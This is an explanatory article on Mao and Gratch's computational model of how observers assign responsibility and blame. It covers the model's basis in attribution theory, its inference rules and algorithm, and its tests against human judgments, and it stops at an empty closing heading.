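# Mao and Gratch's computational model of social causality and blame

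## What were Mao and Gratch trying to model?

Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch's model of social causality is a computer program that works out which of several agents is responsible for an outcome, and how much praise or blame an ordinary observer would give. It uses a record of what the agents said and did, along with background knowledge about which actions have which effects and who has authority over whom. The agents can be people, software or simulated characters. The fullest account is Mao and Gratch's *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (2012), in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

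Mao and Gratch use "social causality" to mean an observer's inference about who brought about an outcome, what those people knew and intended, and whether they acted freely. Planning software of the period mostly reasoned about physical causality, meaning which actions produce which states of the world, but people also want to know who is to blame. *The Social Credit Assignment Problem* (Mao and Gratch, 2003) opens with the Northridge earthquake, which led to 58 deaths in Los Angeles. The earthquake was plainly the physical cause, but blaming it would not have satisfied people, who asked whether building regulators or ill-prepared city officials were responsible for the deaths.

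### The training simulator behind the work

The practical need came from the US Army. The University of Southern California set up its Institute for Creative Technologies in 1999 to bring the simulation and entertainment communities together. One of its projects, the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, aimed to teach decision-making to the leaders of small Army units. *Virtual Humans in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise System*, by Hill, Gratch and colleagues, describes a scenario in which a trainee plays a lieutenant who drives into a Balkan town and finds that one of his soldiers has had an accident with a civilian vehicle. A critically injured boy lies in the street with his mother beside him. Across town, an angry crowd surrounds a weapons inspection team that the platoon is supposed to help. The trainee speaks with "virtual humans", computer-controlled characters who play the sergeant, the medic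 and the mother.

These characters needed to assign blame in order to show believable emotion. The emotion software rated each event on how desirable its consequences were, how likely they were, whether the character could change them, and who deserved credit or blame. Blame separates anger from distress: the mother is distressed by the accident, and becomes angry once she blames the soldiers for it. A character with a poor theory of blame would get angry at the wrong person. In *Modeling Social Emotions and Social Attributions* (2006), Gratch, Mao and Marsella extend the point to guilt, which also depends on judgments about cause, intention and free will.

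According to *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models* (Mao and Gratch, 2005), the training simulator modeled blame poorly because it used physical cause as a substitute, always assigning responsibility to whoever's action directly produced the outcome. This rule easily gives the wrong answer in a chain of command. If an officer overruled his sergeant's advice and split the troop with bad results, the system would assign responsibility to the squad leaders who carried out the order.

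In Hill and colleagues' design, emotion could also lead to blame. The mother's distress motivates her to blame the troops, and blaming them turns her distress into anger. Mao and Gratch left out this motivated blame and modelled the less emotional process by which an observer reasons from evidence to a judgment.

They had after-action reviews in mind as well as the emotion software. In these reviews, soldiers frankly discuss what happened in a team exercise, why, and how to do better. Gratch and Mao (2003), in *Automating After Action Review*, point out that a large simulated exercise can involve thousands of entities, more than a human facilitator can follow, and that many of the decision-makers are programs that cannot take part in the discussion. A model of blame might scan the log for the decisions that mattered. It might also let a simulated sergeant answer questions about whom he blames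 and why.

The 2003 papers called the task the "social credit assignment problem", meaning how to decide which individuals to credit or blame for something several agents did together. In *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)*, Mao and Gratch (2003) presented their approach as preliminary. The first version ran inside Soar, the general architecture for intelligent agents on which the simulator's characters also ran. By 2005 they had begun testing the model, first comparing its answers and those of three simpler or rival models with people's answers. In *Evaluating a computational model of social causality and responsibility*, presented at a 2006 conference in Hakodate, Japan, they reported that the model's intermediate inferences were generally consistent with people's, though the results also suggested some refinements. Mao's dissertation dates from the same year. The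 2012 article brings this work together, with experiments run on a later version of the program written in Java. By then the model had more rules and more evidence behind it, but the psychological theory it was based on had hardly changed.

Mao and Gratch were colleagues at the Institute for Creative Technologies when they began this work. By 2012 Mao had moved to the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. In the article, they acknowledge Chinese research grants and sponsorship from the US Army's Research, Development, and Engineering Command. Gratch, who received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois in 1995, works mainly on computational models of emotion and was the founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, according to USC Dornsife's *Jonathan Gratch*. On a personal web page, *Emotion and Virtual Human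 Research*, Gratch announced a move to Vanderbilt University in fall 2026.

### Attribution theory

Mao and Gratch borrowed their principles of blame from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour and assign responsibility for it. The theory goes back to Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). Heider wanted to know when an observer attributes behaviour to the person and when to the circumstances. For example, if a waiter drops a tray, an observer might think that he was careless or that the tray was too hot to hold.

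Two later psychologists turned this into theories of responsibility. In a 1985 book on blame, Kelly Shaver described an observer who starts from a bad outcome and asks a series of questions about the person involved, blaming that person only if the answers continue to support it. In Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory, control is more basic than intention. People do not hold someone responsible for a cause that was beyond that person's control, but they do hold people responsible for unintended harm, though they judge it less severely than deliberate harm.

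Mao and Gratch distilled the two theories into four attribution variables that an observer has to settle before judging. Suppose a café manager orders a waiter to mop the floor at lunchtime, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. *Cause* is the connection between an action and its effect. It matters for blame only where a human action is involved. Here the waiter's mopping made the floor wet, but if a burst pipe had done so, the observer would have had nobody to judge. *Foreknowledge* is whether the agent knew beforehand that the action would have that effect. *Intention* is a commitment to bring about an act or an outcome. *Coercion* is pressure from a more powerful person or a recognised authority that limits the agent's freedom to choose. The model covers only psychological coercion, such as the manager's order, and not physical force, such as someone pushing the waiter's mop.

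The model distinguishes between act intention and outcome intention. The waiter intended to mop (an act) and intended a clean floor (an outcome), but did not intend the fall. In Gratch and Mao's own example, military planners bomb a weapons factory that has a school inside it. One might assume that they intend the bombing and the loss of the factory, but not the loss of the school. Following Weiner, the model uses outcome intention to determine how responsible someone is. A failed attempt still shows intention, so a waiter who wanted the customer to fall would be blamed almost as much even if she kept her balance.

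Coercion can likewise apply to one effect of an action and not another. If the manager had said only that the floor must be clean by one o'clock, and a broom would have done, then the order would have forced the waiter to clean the floor, but wetting it would have been the waiter's choice. An order therefore excuses an agent only for the effects that every way of obeying it would have produced, and much of the program is devoted to working out which effects those are.

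Cause and coercion identify *who* is responsible, and intention and foreknowledge determine *how much*. Intention counts for more than foreknowledge and implies it, since nobody can mop a floor in order to make a customer fall without knowing that wet floors make people slip. Foreknowledge does not imply intention, because the waiter may know that people slip on wet tiles and still not want anyone to.

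### Cause, responsibility and blame

People don't clearly distinguish cause, responsibility and blame in ordinary speech, but Shaver did, and Tomai and Forbus (2008) clearly summarize the distinctions in *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*. A cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, though it would not suffice alone and a different set might have produced the same result. For example, mopping a floor can cause a fall, but only if someone walks across the wet floor, and spilt soup could have caused the same fall. Responsibility is moral accountability for the outcome, which is distinct from legal liability and from the duties of a formal post. Blame is the moral condemnation that follows when the outcome is reprehensible.

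So the waiter can cause the fall without being responsible for it, if the order could not be carried out without wetting the floor. Some or all of the responsibility then passes to the manager, even though the manager didn't do the mopping. The manager may be responsible but still escape blame by showing that there was broken glass on the floor and that leaving it there would have been worse. Shaver calls this a justification, because the manager accepts responsibility but disputes the blame. Someone making an excuse instead denies responsibility by disputing one of the observer's findings, as when the waiter protests that nobody said the new tiles were slippery. People also blame more strongly when the harm is greater, so a broken wrist draws more blame than a bruise.

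Mao and Gratch took Shaver's terms and basic variables but dropped his strict order of steps, because Weiner's theory does not presume one. The order seems to matter little, and accounts of it differ. The diagram that Mao and Gratch adapted from Shaver in 2003 puts foreknowledge before intention, while Tomai and Forbus list foreknowledge last. A looser procedure also suits a program that has to gather evidence in whatever order people speak and act.

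An important omission is that the model does not yet handle mitigating factors (justifications and excuses), according to the 2012 article. As Tomai and Forbus observe, blame in the model therefore follows directly from responsibility. The omission matters less for excuses, because the most common ones ("I didn't know", "I didn't mean it", "I was told to") are claims about foreknowledge, intention and coercion, which the program already assesses. The program has no similar way to account for justifications. For example, none of its four variables records the difference between killing in self-defence and murder.

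The model also omits two parts of Shaver's scheme, one of its sources. The first is appreciation, the observer's view of whether the agent has the capacity to understand that the outcome is morally wrong. Someone without that capacity bears some responsibility but no blame. Because the model lacks this variable, it would assign equal blame to a small child and an adult who did the same thing with the same knowledge. The second is what an agent *should* have known. The model's foreknowledge covers only what the agent did know, so it largely leaves out negligence. The 2012 article cites a 2008 master's thesis by A. Melissen that tried to add it.

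### A model of what people do

Whether the program's verdicts are right, given these gaps, depends on what standard they are judged by. Mao and Gratch's 2012 article distinguishes three kinds of model by the standard each must meet, and the standard they had in mind for their own was not a moral one.

A normative model prescribes how people ought to assign responsibility and is judged by its consistency with universal principles such as fairness. Most of this work belongs to moral philosophy. Kant, for example, held that it would be rational to apply the same standards to praiseworthy and blameworthy acts, however severe their results. Mao and Gratch knew of only one complete computational model in this tradition, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004. A legal model is meant to reproduce the reasoning of courts and is judged by its consistency with past decisions. Such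 programs go back to the early 1980s and mostly use case-based reasoning, because legal judgment depends heavily on the circumstances. Mao and Gratch argue that laypeople judging everyday conduct follow different rules from courts and deal with a richer range of social situations.

Their own model is descriptive. It aims to capture how people actually judge, so the proper test is whether it agrees with everyday judgments. They chose this standard because a virtual sergeant is meant to give a trainee practice with human reactions. A sergeant who assigned blame like a Kantian or an appeal court would be bad practice, however sound his reasoning. The descriptive standard also has the advantage that a survey can show the model to be wrong. A moral argument cannot, because if most people blame someone unfairly, the model should blame that person too.

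Some of the model's simplifications fall short of this standard. The philosopher Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people use different criteria for credit and blame, but the program applies one set of rules to both. In this respect it is closer to Kant than to the people it is meant to imitate. Mao and Gratch acknowledge the mismatch and leave an asymmetric version to future work. They also acknowledge that people are biased about their own part in a success or a failure. In the program, an agent judges itself by the same procedure it uses to judge others, so a virtual sergeant would admit his mistakes more readily than most real sergeants do. Any difference between an agent's verdict on itself and another agent's verdict on it has to come from what each one knows, believes or prefers.

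## How does the model reach a verdict?

The program first uses rules about conversation and plans to infer what each agent knew and intended, and who forced whom. A short algorithm then uses these inferences to find the responsible agent and judge how responsible that agent is.

Mao and Gratch illustrate both stages with an exchange from the Army training simulator. The trainee, playing the lieutenant, has to reinforce another unit, 1-6, while the injured boy still needs help. He orders his sergeant to send two of the troop's four squads ahead. The sergeant objects, the lieutenant insists, and a squad leader carries out the order. This leaves the troop split and weakened ("fractured"), and the sergeant has to judge who is to blame.

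### The plan tree

The program has four inputs. As events unfold, the simulator supplies the actions that agents perform and the sequence of speech acts. The other two inputs are background knowledge about which actions have which effects and who has authority over whom, both of which are stored in the plan tree.

The sergeant's tree has "support unit 1-6" at the top. This is an abstract action, which agents must break down before they can carry it out. It can be done by sending one squad or two. Each option consists of two primitive actions, which agents can perform directly. In one, the chosen squad or squads move forward, and in the other, the remaining squads do. "Support unit 1-6" is an "or" node because somebody must choose between the alternatives. "Send two squads" is an "and" node because there is only one way to do it, which includes every step below it.

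Each action in the tree has preconditions, effects, a performer and an authority, and the performer cannot act until the authority gives permission. The squad leader needs the sergeant's permission to move two squads forward, the sergeant needs the lieutenant's permission to send them, and the lieutenant supports unit 1-6 on his own authority. Effects that matter to the perceiver also have a utility, a number for how good or bad they are. For the sergeant, supporting unit 1-6 has positive utility and fracturing the troop has negative utility.

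The effects of an abstract action depend on how many ways there are to do it. The program works them out from the bottom of the tree upwards:

- If A is primitive, effect(A) is the set of all its effects.
- If there is one way to do A, with steps a₁ to aₙ, then effect(A) = effect(a₁) ∪ … ∪ effect(aₙ), which is everything that any step produces.
- If a₁ to aₙ are alternative ways to do A, then effect(A) = effect(a₁) ∩ … ∩ effect(aₙ), which is only what all the alternatives produce.

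Mao and Gratch call an effect of an action definite if it follows from every way of doing the action, and indefinite if it follows from only some. For example, sending one squad would support unit 1-6 and secure the route, while sending two would support unit 1-6 and fracture the troop. The only definite effect of "support unit 1-6" is therefore that the unit gets its support. The secured route and the fractured troop are indefinite effects.

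### Inferences from dialogue

The model uses seventeen rules to draw conclusions from what agents say. They are written in predicate logic, but the program runs them as if-then rules and does not use them to prove theorems. The simulator's language software first turns each utterance into a speech act, so the rules don't process English directly. The rules assume that speakers tell the truth, keep to the point and understand one another. Each rule applies only if the perceiver has no belief that contradicts its conclusion.

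When one agent informs another of something, the program infers that both now know it. It infers what the speaker wants from a request and what the speaker intends from an order. Only a superior can give an order, but a superior's orders and requests both put the hearer under an obligation.

The hearer's reply provides further evidence. A hearer who accepts without being obliged to, or who wanted to do the thing anyway, intends to do it, while one who refuses does not. A counter-proposal is more informative because it shows that both sides know of an alternative, that the hearer wants it and that the hearer does not intend the original action. If the speaker then repeats the order, the program infers that the speaker does not intend the alternative.

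The evidence for coercion comes from accepting an obligation. In simplified form, the rule is:

no earlier intend(x, p) + obligation(x, p, y) + accept(x, p) ⇒ coerce(y, x, p)

If x accepts an obligation to y to do p, and the perceiver has no evidence that x already intended to do p, then y coerced x. A second rule applies when x has clearly shown unwillingness, for example by objecting, which is stronger evidence of coercion. An order does not coerce someone who already intended to do the same thing. Mao and Gratch's 2003 version of the model lacked this exception. Anyone who accepted what a superior wanted counted as coerced, so an eager subordinate could escape responsibility as easily as a reluctant one.

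The program does not use the difference between strong and weak evidence of coercion when it assigns responsibility. Tomai and Forbus explain in *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* that Mao meant this distinction for a later, probabilistic version. For now, the program treats a soldier who protests and then obeys as no less responsible than one who obeys in silence.

The model treats people as intending what others coerce them to do. For example, someone who hands a wallet to a robber does so intentionally, to stay alive. The model attaches a time to every belief, so the sergeant can lack the intention when he objects and have it once he gives in. This intention does not count against him, because the algorithm moves responsibility to the coercer before it checks intention.

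### Inferences from the plan

Another 26 rules use the plan tree, and the most important ones specify how coercion passes down it. An order to perform a primitive action forces the agent to bring about all its effects. An order to perform an abstract action that can be done in only one way forces the agent to carry out every step and bring about all their effects. If there are several ways, the order doesn't force the agent to choose any particular one, so it forces only the definite effects.

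The lieutenant forces the sergeant to fracture the troop by ordering him to send two squads. If the lieutenant had ordered him only to support unit 1-6, the sergeant would have had to support it, but he would have been responsible for the fracture because sending two squads would have been his own choice.

Some effects depend on a further condition. Suppose mopping the café floor makes it slippery only if there is soap in the bucket. If the soap was there from the start, the manager's order to mop forces the waiter to make the floor slippery. If the waiter added the soap himself, the order does not force this effect, because he could have left it out. If the cook added it, the cook shares in the coercion.

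People can also coerce others by taking away their options. If the manager orders the waiter to clean the floor and someone else has locked up the brooms, the waiter has to mop, and whoever locked up the brooms is one of the coercers. The 2012 article gives four rules for cases where only one option is left, but the Java program used in the experiments did not include them.

Intention is harder to infer from a plan. An agent who freely intends an action must intend at least one of its effects, but it may not be clear which. One set of rules compares the chosen action with an alternative the agent rejected. If the chosen action has all the effects of the alternative and one more, the program infers that the agent intended the extra effect. If the rejected action has the extra effect instead, the program infers that the agent did not intend it. If each action has an effect that the other lacks,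 the comparison doesn't show whether the agent intended any particular effect.

When neither dialogue nor these comparisons give a clear answer, the program can use intention recognition. It compares the observed actions with a library of plans and picks the plan that best explains them, using probabilities if the match is incomplete. It then treats the agent as intending the plan's goal and any effects that make a necessary later step possible. It treats all other effects as unintended side effects, such as the harm to the school inside the bombed weapons factory.

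Foreknowledge is simpler. The program assumes that the performer and the authority both know the effects listed in the tree, unless the perceiver has reason to think otherwise. It also infers foreknowledge from intention.

### The attribution algorithm

The algorithm takes one outcome at a time and searches the observed actions for one that caused the outcome or whose performer intended it. The intention test covers failed attempts. The performer of that action becomes the primary responsible agent, at least provisionally, and other agents whose actions made that action possible become secondary responsible agents.

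The algorithm then checks whether the authority over the action coerced the performer into bringing about the outcome. If so, it makes the authority the primary responsible agent, moves one level up the tree and checks again. It stops when it finds no coercion or reaches the top.

Finally, the algorithm grades responsibility as high if the primary responsible agent intended the outcome, low if the agent did not, and medium if there is no clear evidence either way. It multiplies this grade by the outcome's utility to get the amount of credit or blame. If events have several outcomes, the algorithm runs once for each and then groups the results by agent.

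Foreknowledge affects the grade less than the psychological theory would suggest. In their 2005 summary of that theory, Mao and Gratch wrote that the less an agent could foresee, the less responsibility observers assign. In the 2003 version of the model, an agent who had not foreseen the outcome got the grade "low". But in the 2012 algorithm, foreknowledge matters only because an agent who lacks it cannot have intended the outcome. Someone who knew an action would do harm, but did not intend the harm, gets the same low grade as someone who did not know.

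When a subordinate is coerced, the program shifts all the responsibility to the coercer, whereas attribution theory allows an order to shift only some of it. Tomai and Forbus count this among the model's main limitations, along with its use of yes-or-no values for variables that the theory treats as matters of degree. The version they examined also had only two grades, high and low.

### The lieutenant and the sergeant

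In the paper's example, the sergeant is the perceiver, so the program uses only what he knows and what he has seen and heard. When the lieutenant first orders him to send two squads, the sergeant infers that the lieutenant intends this and that he himself is obliged to do it. He replies that it is a bad idea because it would split their forces, so both men now know about that effect. He then proposes sending one squad ahead to scout. Both now know of this alternative, and it is clear that the sergeant wants it and does not intend to send two squads.

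The lieutenant repeats his order, which shows that he does not intend to send only one squad. The sergeant gives in, "against my recommendation", which is strong evidence that the lieutenant coerced him. The sergeant then orders the squad leader, Lopez, to move two squads forward. Lopez had shown no earlier intention to move them but agrees, and the sergeant infers that he has coerced Lopez.

The causal rules add the remaining beliefs. There was only one way to carry out the order to send two squads, so the lieutenant forced the sergeant to fracture the troop. Moving the squads was a primitive action, so the sergeant forced Lopez to do the same. The sergeant also believes that the lieutenant intended the fracture, based on a comparison of the two options. The algorithm then starts with Lopez, whose action directly fractured the troop, and makes three passes:

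| Pass | Action | Performer | Authority | Did the authority force the fracture? | Responsible agent after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move two squads forward | Squad leader | Sergeant | Yes | Sergeant |
| 2 | Send two squads | Sergeant | Lieutenant | Yes | Lieutenant |
| 3 | Support unit 1-6 | Lieutenant | Lieutenant | No clear evidence | Lieutenant |

The third pass reaches the top of the tree, so the lieutenant remains responsible. The grade is high because the sergeant believes the lieutenant intended the fracture.

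The program's choice of the lieutenant is convincing, but the high grade is much less so. He presumably wanted to support unit 1-6 and accepted the fracture. The program infers that he intended the fracture because only two effects matter to the sergeant. Both options support unit 1-6, but only sending two squads also fractures the troop, so the program takes that difference to be his goal. He more likely chose two squads because they would give more support than one, but the tree records only whether unit 1-6 gets support, not how much.

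A small change in the sergeant's goals could also have changed the result. If the sergeant had cared about securing the route as well, each option would have had an effect that the other lacked, and comparing them would not have shown what the lieutenant intended. The program could then have used intention recognition. If it had inferred that the lieutenant's goal was to support unit 1-6, the fracture would have been a side effect and the grade would have been low.

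The sergeant's counter-proposal affects how much blame the lieutenant gets, but not the sergeant's own share. If the sergeant had obeyed at once, the lieutenant would still have coerced him and would still be responsible. But the program would have had no evidence that the lieutenant knew of an alternative, so it could not have compared the two options. The lieutenant's grade would then have been medium, or low if the program recognised his goal.

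The verdict also depends on who is judging. If Lopez had heard only the sergeant's order to him, the program would have had no evidence that anyone had coerced the sergeant, so it would have stopped one level lower and held the sergeant responsible.

### What the model leaves out

The model ignores justifications, so the lieutenant in the example would get just as much blame for the fracture even if he had split the troop because unit 1-6 was about to be overrun.

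Negligence makes no difference either. If the sergeant believed that the lieutenant did not know what splitting the troop would do, the grade would be low, whether the lieutenant could not have known or had ignored his training. The program also has no rule for superiors who fail to step in. Tomai and Forbus add one to their own model, so that an authority who knows that a subordinate's choice may do harm and does not discourage it can share the responsibility.

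Mao and Gratch acknowledge that people are biased about their own part in events, and that real judgments also vary with the perceiver's emotions, personality and wish to make a good impression. In related work from 2007, Gratch and two other colleagues gave agents different styles of explaining events based on their personalities, but the basic model does not include these styles.

Mao and Gratch also cite Eric D'Arcy, who argued in 1963 that people apply stricter criteria when giving credit than when assigning blame. In the example, the same three passes would make the lieutenant responsible for supporting unit 1-6, which is to his credit. But comparing the two options cannot show that he intended this, because both would support the unit. Without intention recognition, the model would give him a high grade for the harm but only a medium one for the good he was presumably trying to do.

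## How well does it match human judgments?

Mao and Gratch compared the model with people in two studies. One used stories about a company to check the model's inferences about knowledge, intention and coercion. The other used stories about a firing squad to compare its final judgments of blame with those of three other models. The model usually picked the person whom people blamed most, but it was much worse at predicting how much they blamed that person.

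### The company program study

Mao and Gratch used a story that Joshua Knobe published in 2003 and wrote three variants of it. In Knobe's story, a vice president tells the chairman of the company that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment.

The participants were 48 computer science graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California, where the model was developed. Twelve of them read all four stories and the other 36 read two each, which gave 30 sets of answers per story. They answered yes-or-no questions about what the characters knew, wanted and intended, and about who had coerced whom. For each answer, they marked the lines of the story they had relied on. Finally, they rated how much they blamed each character for the harm, from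 1 ("little") to 6 ("lots").

| Story | What happens | Average blame: chairman | Average blame: vice president | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken report | The vice president proposes the program and cites a report that it is harmless. The chairman agrees. | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president, low |
| Plain order | The vice president warns of the harm. The chairman orders the program anyway. | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman, low |
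| Overruled objection | The vice president also suggests a harmless but less profitable program. The chairman insists on the harmful one. | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman, low |
| Free choice | A simple way of running the program does harm and a complex way does not, with equal profits. The chairman allows either, and the vice president picks the simple way. | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president, high |

The model did well on the yes-or-no questions. It gave the majority's answer to all 17 of them and agreed with 446 of the 510 individual answers, or 87%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Mao and Gratch also calculated Cohen's kappa:

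kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the model and each participant averaged 0.732, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the scale Mao and Gratch used. The other models have no comparable score because they do not infer these beliefs.

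Mao and Gratch also checked whether the model's rules relied on the same lines of the story as people did. They counted a line as a match if the rule and the participant both used it or both ignored it. The average match was 0.85, so a rule and a participant typically disagreed on one line per story. This measure is generous because most lines are irrelevant to most questions. If a rule relied on one line of a six-line story and a participant relied on a different line, the match would still be 0.67. The rule that treats side effects as unintended had the lowest match, 0.70.

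Some of the disagreements arose because people used knowledge about jobs that the model lacks. In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had assumed a vice president would want higher profits because of her role. In the free-choice story, nine of the 30 denied that the chairman had coerced her into raising profits, apparently for the same reason. Participants also disagreed about how much resistance to expect from her. Eight thought that the plain order did not coerce her, and four of them cited the line in which she says "Ok" and carries it out. Mao and Gratch inferred that these four expected her to negotiate first.

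The design of the study favoured the model. Mao and Gratch used the model's rules to guide their changes to the story, adding or altering lines to supply the evidence that particular rules need, and each question tested the conclusion of one or two rules. They also translated the stories into the model's logical notation themselves, including the chairman's goal of raising profits. The results are therefore good evidence that people reach much the same conclusions that the rules produce when a story states the relevant facts, but weaker evidence that the rules capture what people would notice in a story written for some other purpose.

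The model used a rule that compares a chosen option with a rejected one to conclude that the lieutenant intended to fracture his troop. None of the yes-or-no questions tested this rule. Mao and Gratch tested it only in the Army scenario, and the article reports no human judgments of that scenario.

### The chairman's low grade

In all four stories, the model assigned the most blame to the same character as people did, but its grades were often wrong. It picked the chairman in the plain-order and overruled-objection stories, but graded his blame "low" both times, according to the article's appendix. Participants gave him 5.63 out of 6, the highest average in the study. The vice president in the free-choice story got a "high" from the model but only 5.20 from people. The model also gave the chairman the same grade as the vice president who had relied on a mistaken report, whom people rated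 at 3.73. The severity of the harm cannot explain these differences, because the model treated it as medium in every story. Mao and Gratch do not address the grades in their discussion of the results.

The low grade follows from the side-effect rule. The chairman wanted profit, so the model treated the environmental harm as unintended. In the plain-order story, 20 of the 30 participants also said he did not intend the harm, but they still blamed him heavily. Even if the other ten all gave him the maximum of 6, these 20 must have given him at least 5.4 on average.

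The model's error was to assign little blame for unintended harm. People probably blamed the chairman because he knew about the harm and went ahead anyway, and the algorithm gives no extra weight to that. His average blame rating was only 3.00 in the mistaken-report story, where he had been told that the program was harmless. That comparison is imperfect, because in that story he was also approving someone else's proposal.

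The lieutenant got a high grade for behaving much like the chairman in the overruled-objection story. Both men heard a warning from a subordinate, turned down an alternative that would have avoided the harm, and insisted. The model treated them differently because it was given the chairman's goal but had to infer the lieutenant's by comparing his options. If Mao and Gratch had listed "higher profits" as an effect of both company programs and compared them in the same way, the harm would have been the only difference, and the model would have concluded that the chairman intended it.

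The vice president's high grade in the free-choice story is closer to people's ratings, but it probably comes from the same kind of comparison. Both ways of running the program raise profits, so the only recorded difference between them is the harm. She more likely chose the simple way for its simplicity than to cause harm.

### Ranking blame without numbers

Tomai and Forbus compared the model with the same ratings in 2008. They objected to its yes-or-no variables and to its placing all the blame on one party, and they pointed out that its grades of blame do not match people's. The ratings support their objection about placing all the blame on one party. The character the model did not blame never averaged less than 3.00, and the chairman got 4.13 in the free-choice story even though the vice president had chosen the harmful way. Mao and Gratch also observed that participants tended to blame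 more than one character.

Tomai and Forbus proposed an alternative based on qualitative process theory, Forbus's earlier method for reasoning about quantities without assigning them numbers. Their model might record that responsibility rises with intention, but not by how much. It sorts people into four groups: those who caused the harm unknowingly, those who knew but did not intend it, those who intended it under coercion, and those who intended it freely. It rates people in the last group more responsible than everyone else. Within a group, it compares people on whichever variable matters most there. Among coerced people, for instance, the vice president who objected was under stronger coercion than the one who said "Ok", so the model rates her less responsible. Mao and Gratch's algorithm ignores that difference in coercion.

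The alternative treats intention as a matter of degree, which avoids the chairman's low grade. If someone is certain that an action will do harm and still performs or authorises it, the model infers at least some intention to harm. The chairman who gives the orders is therefore in the most responsible group. The chairman in the free-choice story is also in that group, because he knew about the harm and did not steer his subordinate away from it. He ranks below the others in the group because he left the choice to her.

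People rated the blame of two characters in each of four stories, which gives eight average ratings and 28 pairs to compare. Tomai and Forbus's model ranked 21 of these pairs, all in agreement with people's ratings, and left seven unranked. Three of the unranked pairs compared the two chairmen who gave orders and the vice president in the free-choice story with one another. The other four compared characters who did not know about the harm with vice presidents who knew but were coerced. Mao and Gratch's model does worse on the same test. If the character it leaves out counts as having no blame, its grades rank 15 pairs correctly and four incorrectly, and leave nine tied.

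The perfect record is less impressive because Tomai and Forbus had already tried an earlier version of their model on the same data. That 2007 version ranked 23 pairs correctly, left four unranked and got one wrong. Following Shaver's theory, it assigned more responsibility to someone who knowingly does harm under coercion than to someone who does not know about the harm. But people blamed the vice president with the mistaken report more than the one whose objection was overruled (3.73 against 3.23).

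The 2008 version no longer compares those two groups, which removed the error along with three correct rankings. It also added a rule that someone closer to the source of false information has more control over the outcome. With that rule, the model correctly ranks the vice president above the chairman in the mistaken-report story. Both changes are reasonable, but only tests on new stories could show whether they hold more generally. Some of the rankings also depend on tiny differences. One of the three correct rankings that were removed was based on average ratings of 3.77 and 3.73, and Mao and Gratch do not report how much individual ratings varied.

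A ranking has limited uses as well. Tomai and Forbus acknowledge that their model could not decide whether someone was blameworthy enough to report.

### The firing squad study

The firing squad study compared the model's final verdicts with people's. Mao and Gratch reported it in 2005 and again in the 2012 article. They gave 27 staff and graduate students at their university four stories about a squad of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. In the first three stories, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. Participants chose who had physically caused the death, who was responsible and who deserved blame, from options that included the marksmen with live bullets, all the marksmen, the commander, and combinations of these. They also said whether the marksmen had been coerced.

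Two of the rival models were very simple. The simple cause model blames whoever fired the live bullets, as the Army simulator's old rule would have. The simple authority model blames the highest-ranking person.

The third rival was Chockler and Halpern's normative model, which bases responsibility on how close an action came to making a difference. An outcome depends on an action if it would not have happened without it. If an action is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is:

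1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that action. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the outcome, but if five had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6–5 win, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. An action that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

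Their degree of blame is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In the firing squad, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But every marksman thought there was a one-in-ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

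Mao and Gratch compared each model's answer about blame with the most common human answer:

| Story | Whom people mostly blamed | Simple cause | Simple authority | Chockler and Halpern | Social causality model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | All the marksmen | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The commander orders the squad to shoot | Commander | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The squad refuses, the commander insists, and they shoot | Commander | No | Yes | No | Yes |
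| The commander orders them to shoot, but each marksman chooses live bullets or blanks | Marksmen with live bullets, with or without the commander | Partial | No | Not scored | Partial |

In the story without a commander, 19 of the 27 participants blamed all the marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets and five blamed nobody. The social causality model matched the majority. It assigned blame to all the marksmen because it treated the shooting as a team plan to kill the prisoner. In such a plan, everyone who takes part intends the death, so the marksmen with blanks had tried to kill him and failed.

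When the commander gives an order, the model classifies the squad as coerced and assigns all the blame to him. The result is the same if the squad refuses at first, although more participants blamed him in that case. When the marksmen can choose their ammunition, the order forces them to shoot but not to kill, so the model assigns the blame to those who chose live bullets. Participants were split between blaming only those marksmen and blaming the commander as well, so Mao and Gratch counted this as a partial match.

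The social causality model had the best record of the four, but the study was not a demanding test of it. The simple authority model matched two of the stories. A rule that blamed the commander if there was one, and otherwise everyone who fired, would have matched three without considering intention or coercion. The social causality model's results differ from that rule's only on the story about choosing ammunition, which the model matched only partially, as the simple cause model did.

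The scoring also put Chockler and Halpern's model at a disadvantage. In the two stories where people blamed only the commander, it assigns the commander a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman 1/10. Mao and Gratch treated this as blaming everyone and counted it as a mismatch. But a participant who blamed the commander ten times as much as each marksman might well have chosen "the commanding officer" from the list. In the company study, which had asked for ratings, people gave substantial blame to subordinates who followed orders.

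Mao and Gratch's objection that Chockler and Halpern's model leaves out intention is more persuasive. In that model, a marksman who fired by mistake would get as much blame as one who meant to kill. Mao and Gratch also argue that it is hard to write the model's equations for a conversation, where what people say and the order they say it in can vary freely.

Both studies used small samples from a single university, so it is unclear how well the results apply to other people. The model is also supposed to assign credit, but every story was about harm, so neither study tested whether it assigns credit as people do.

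### Later models of graded blame

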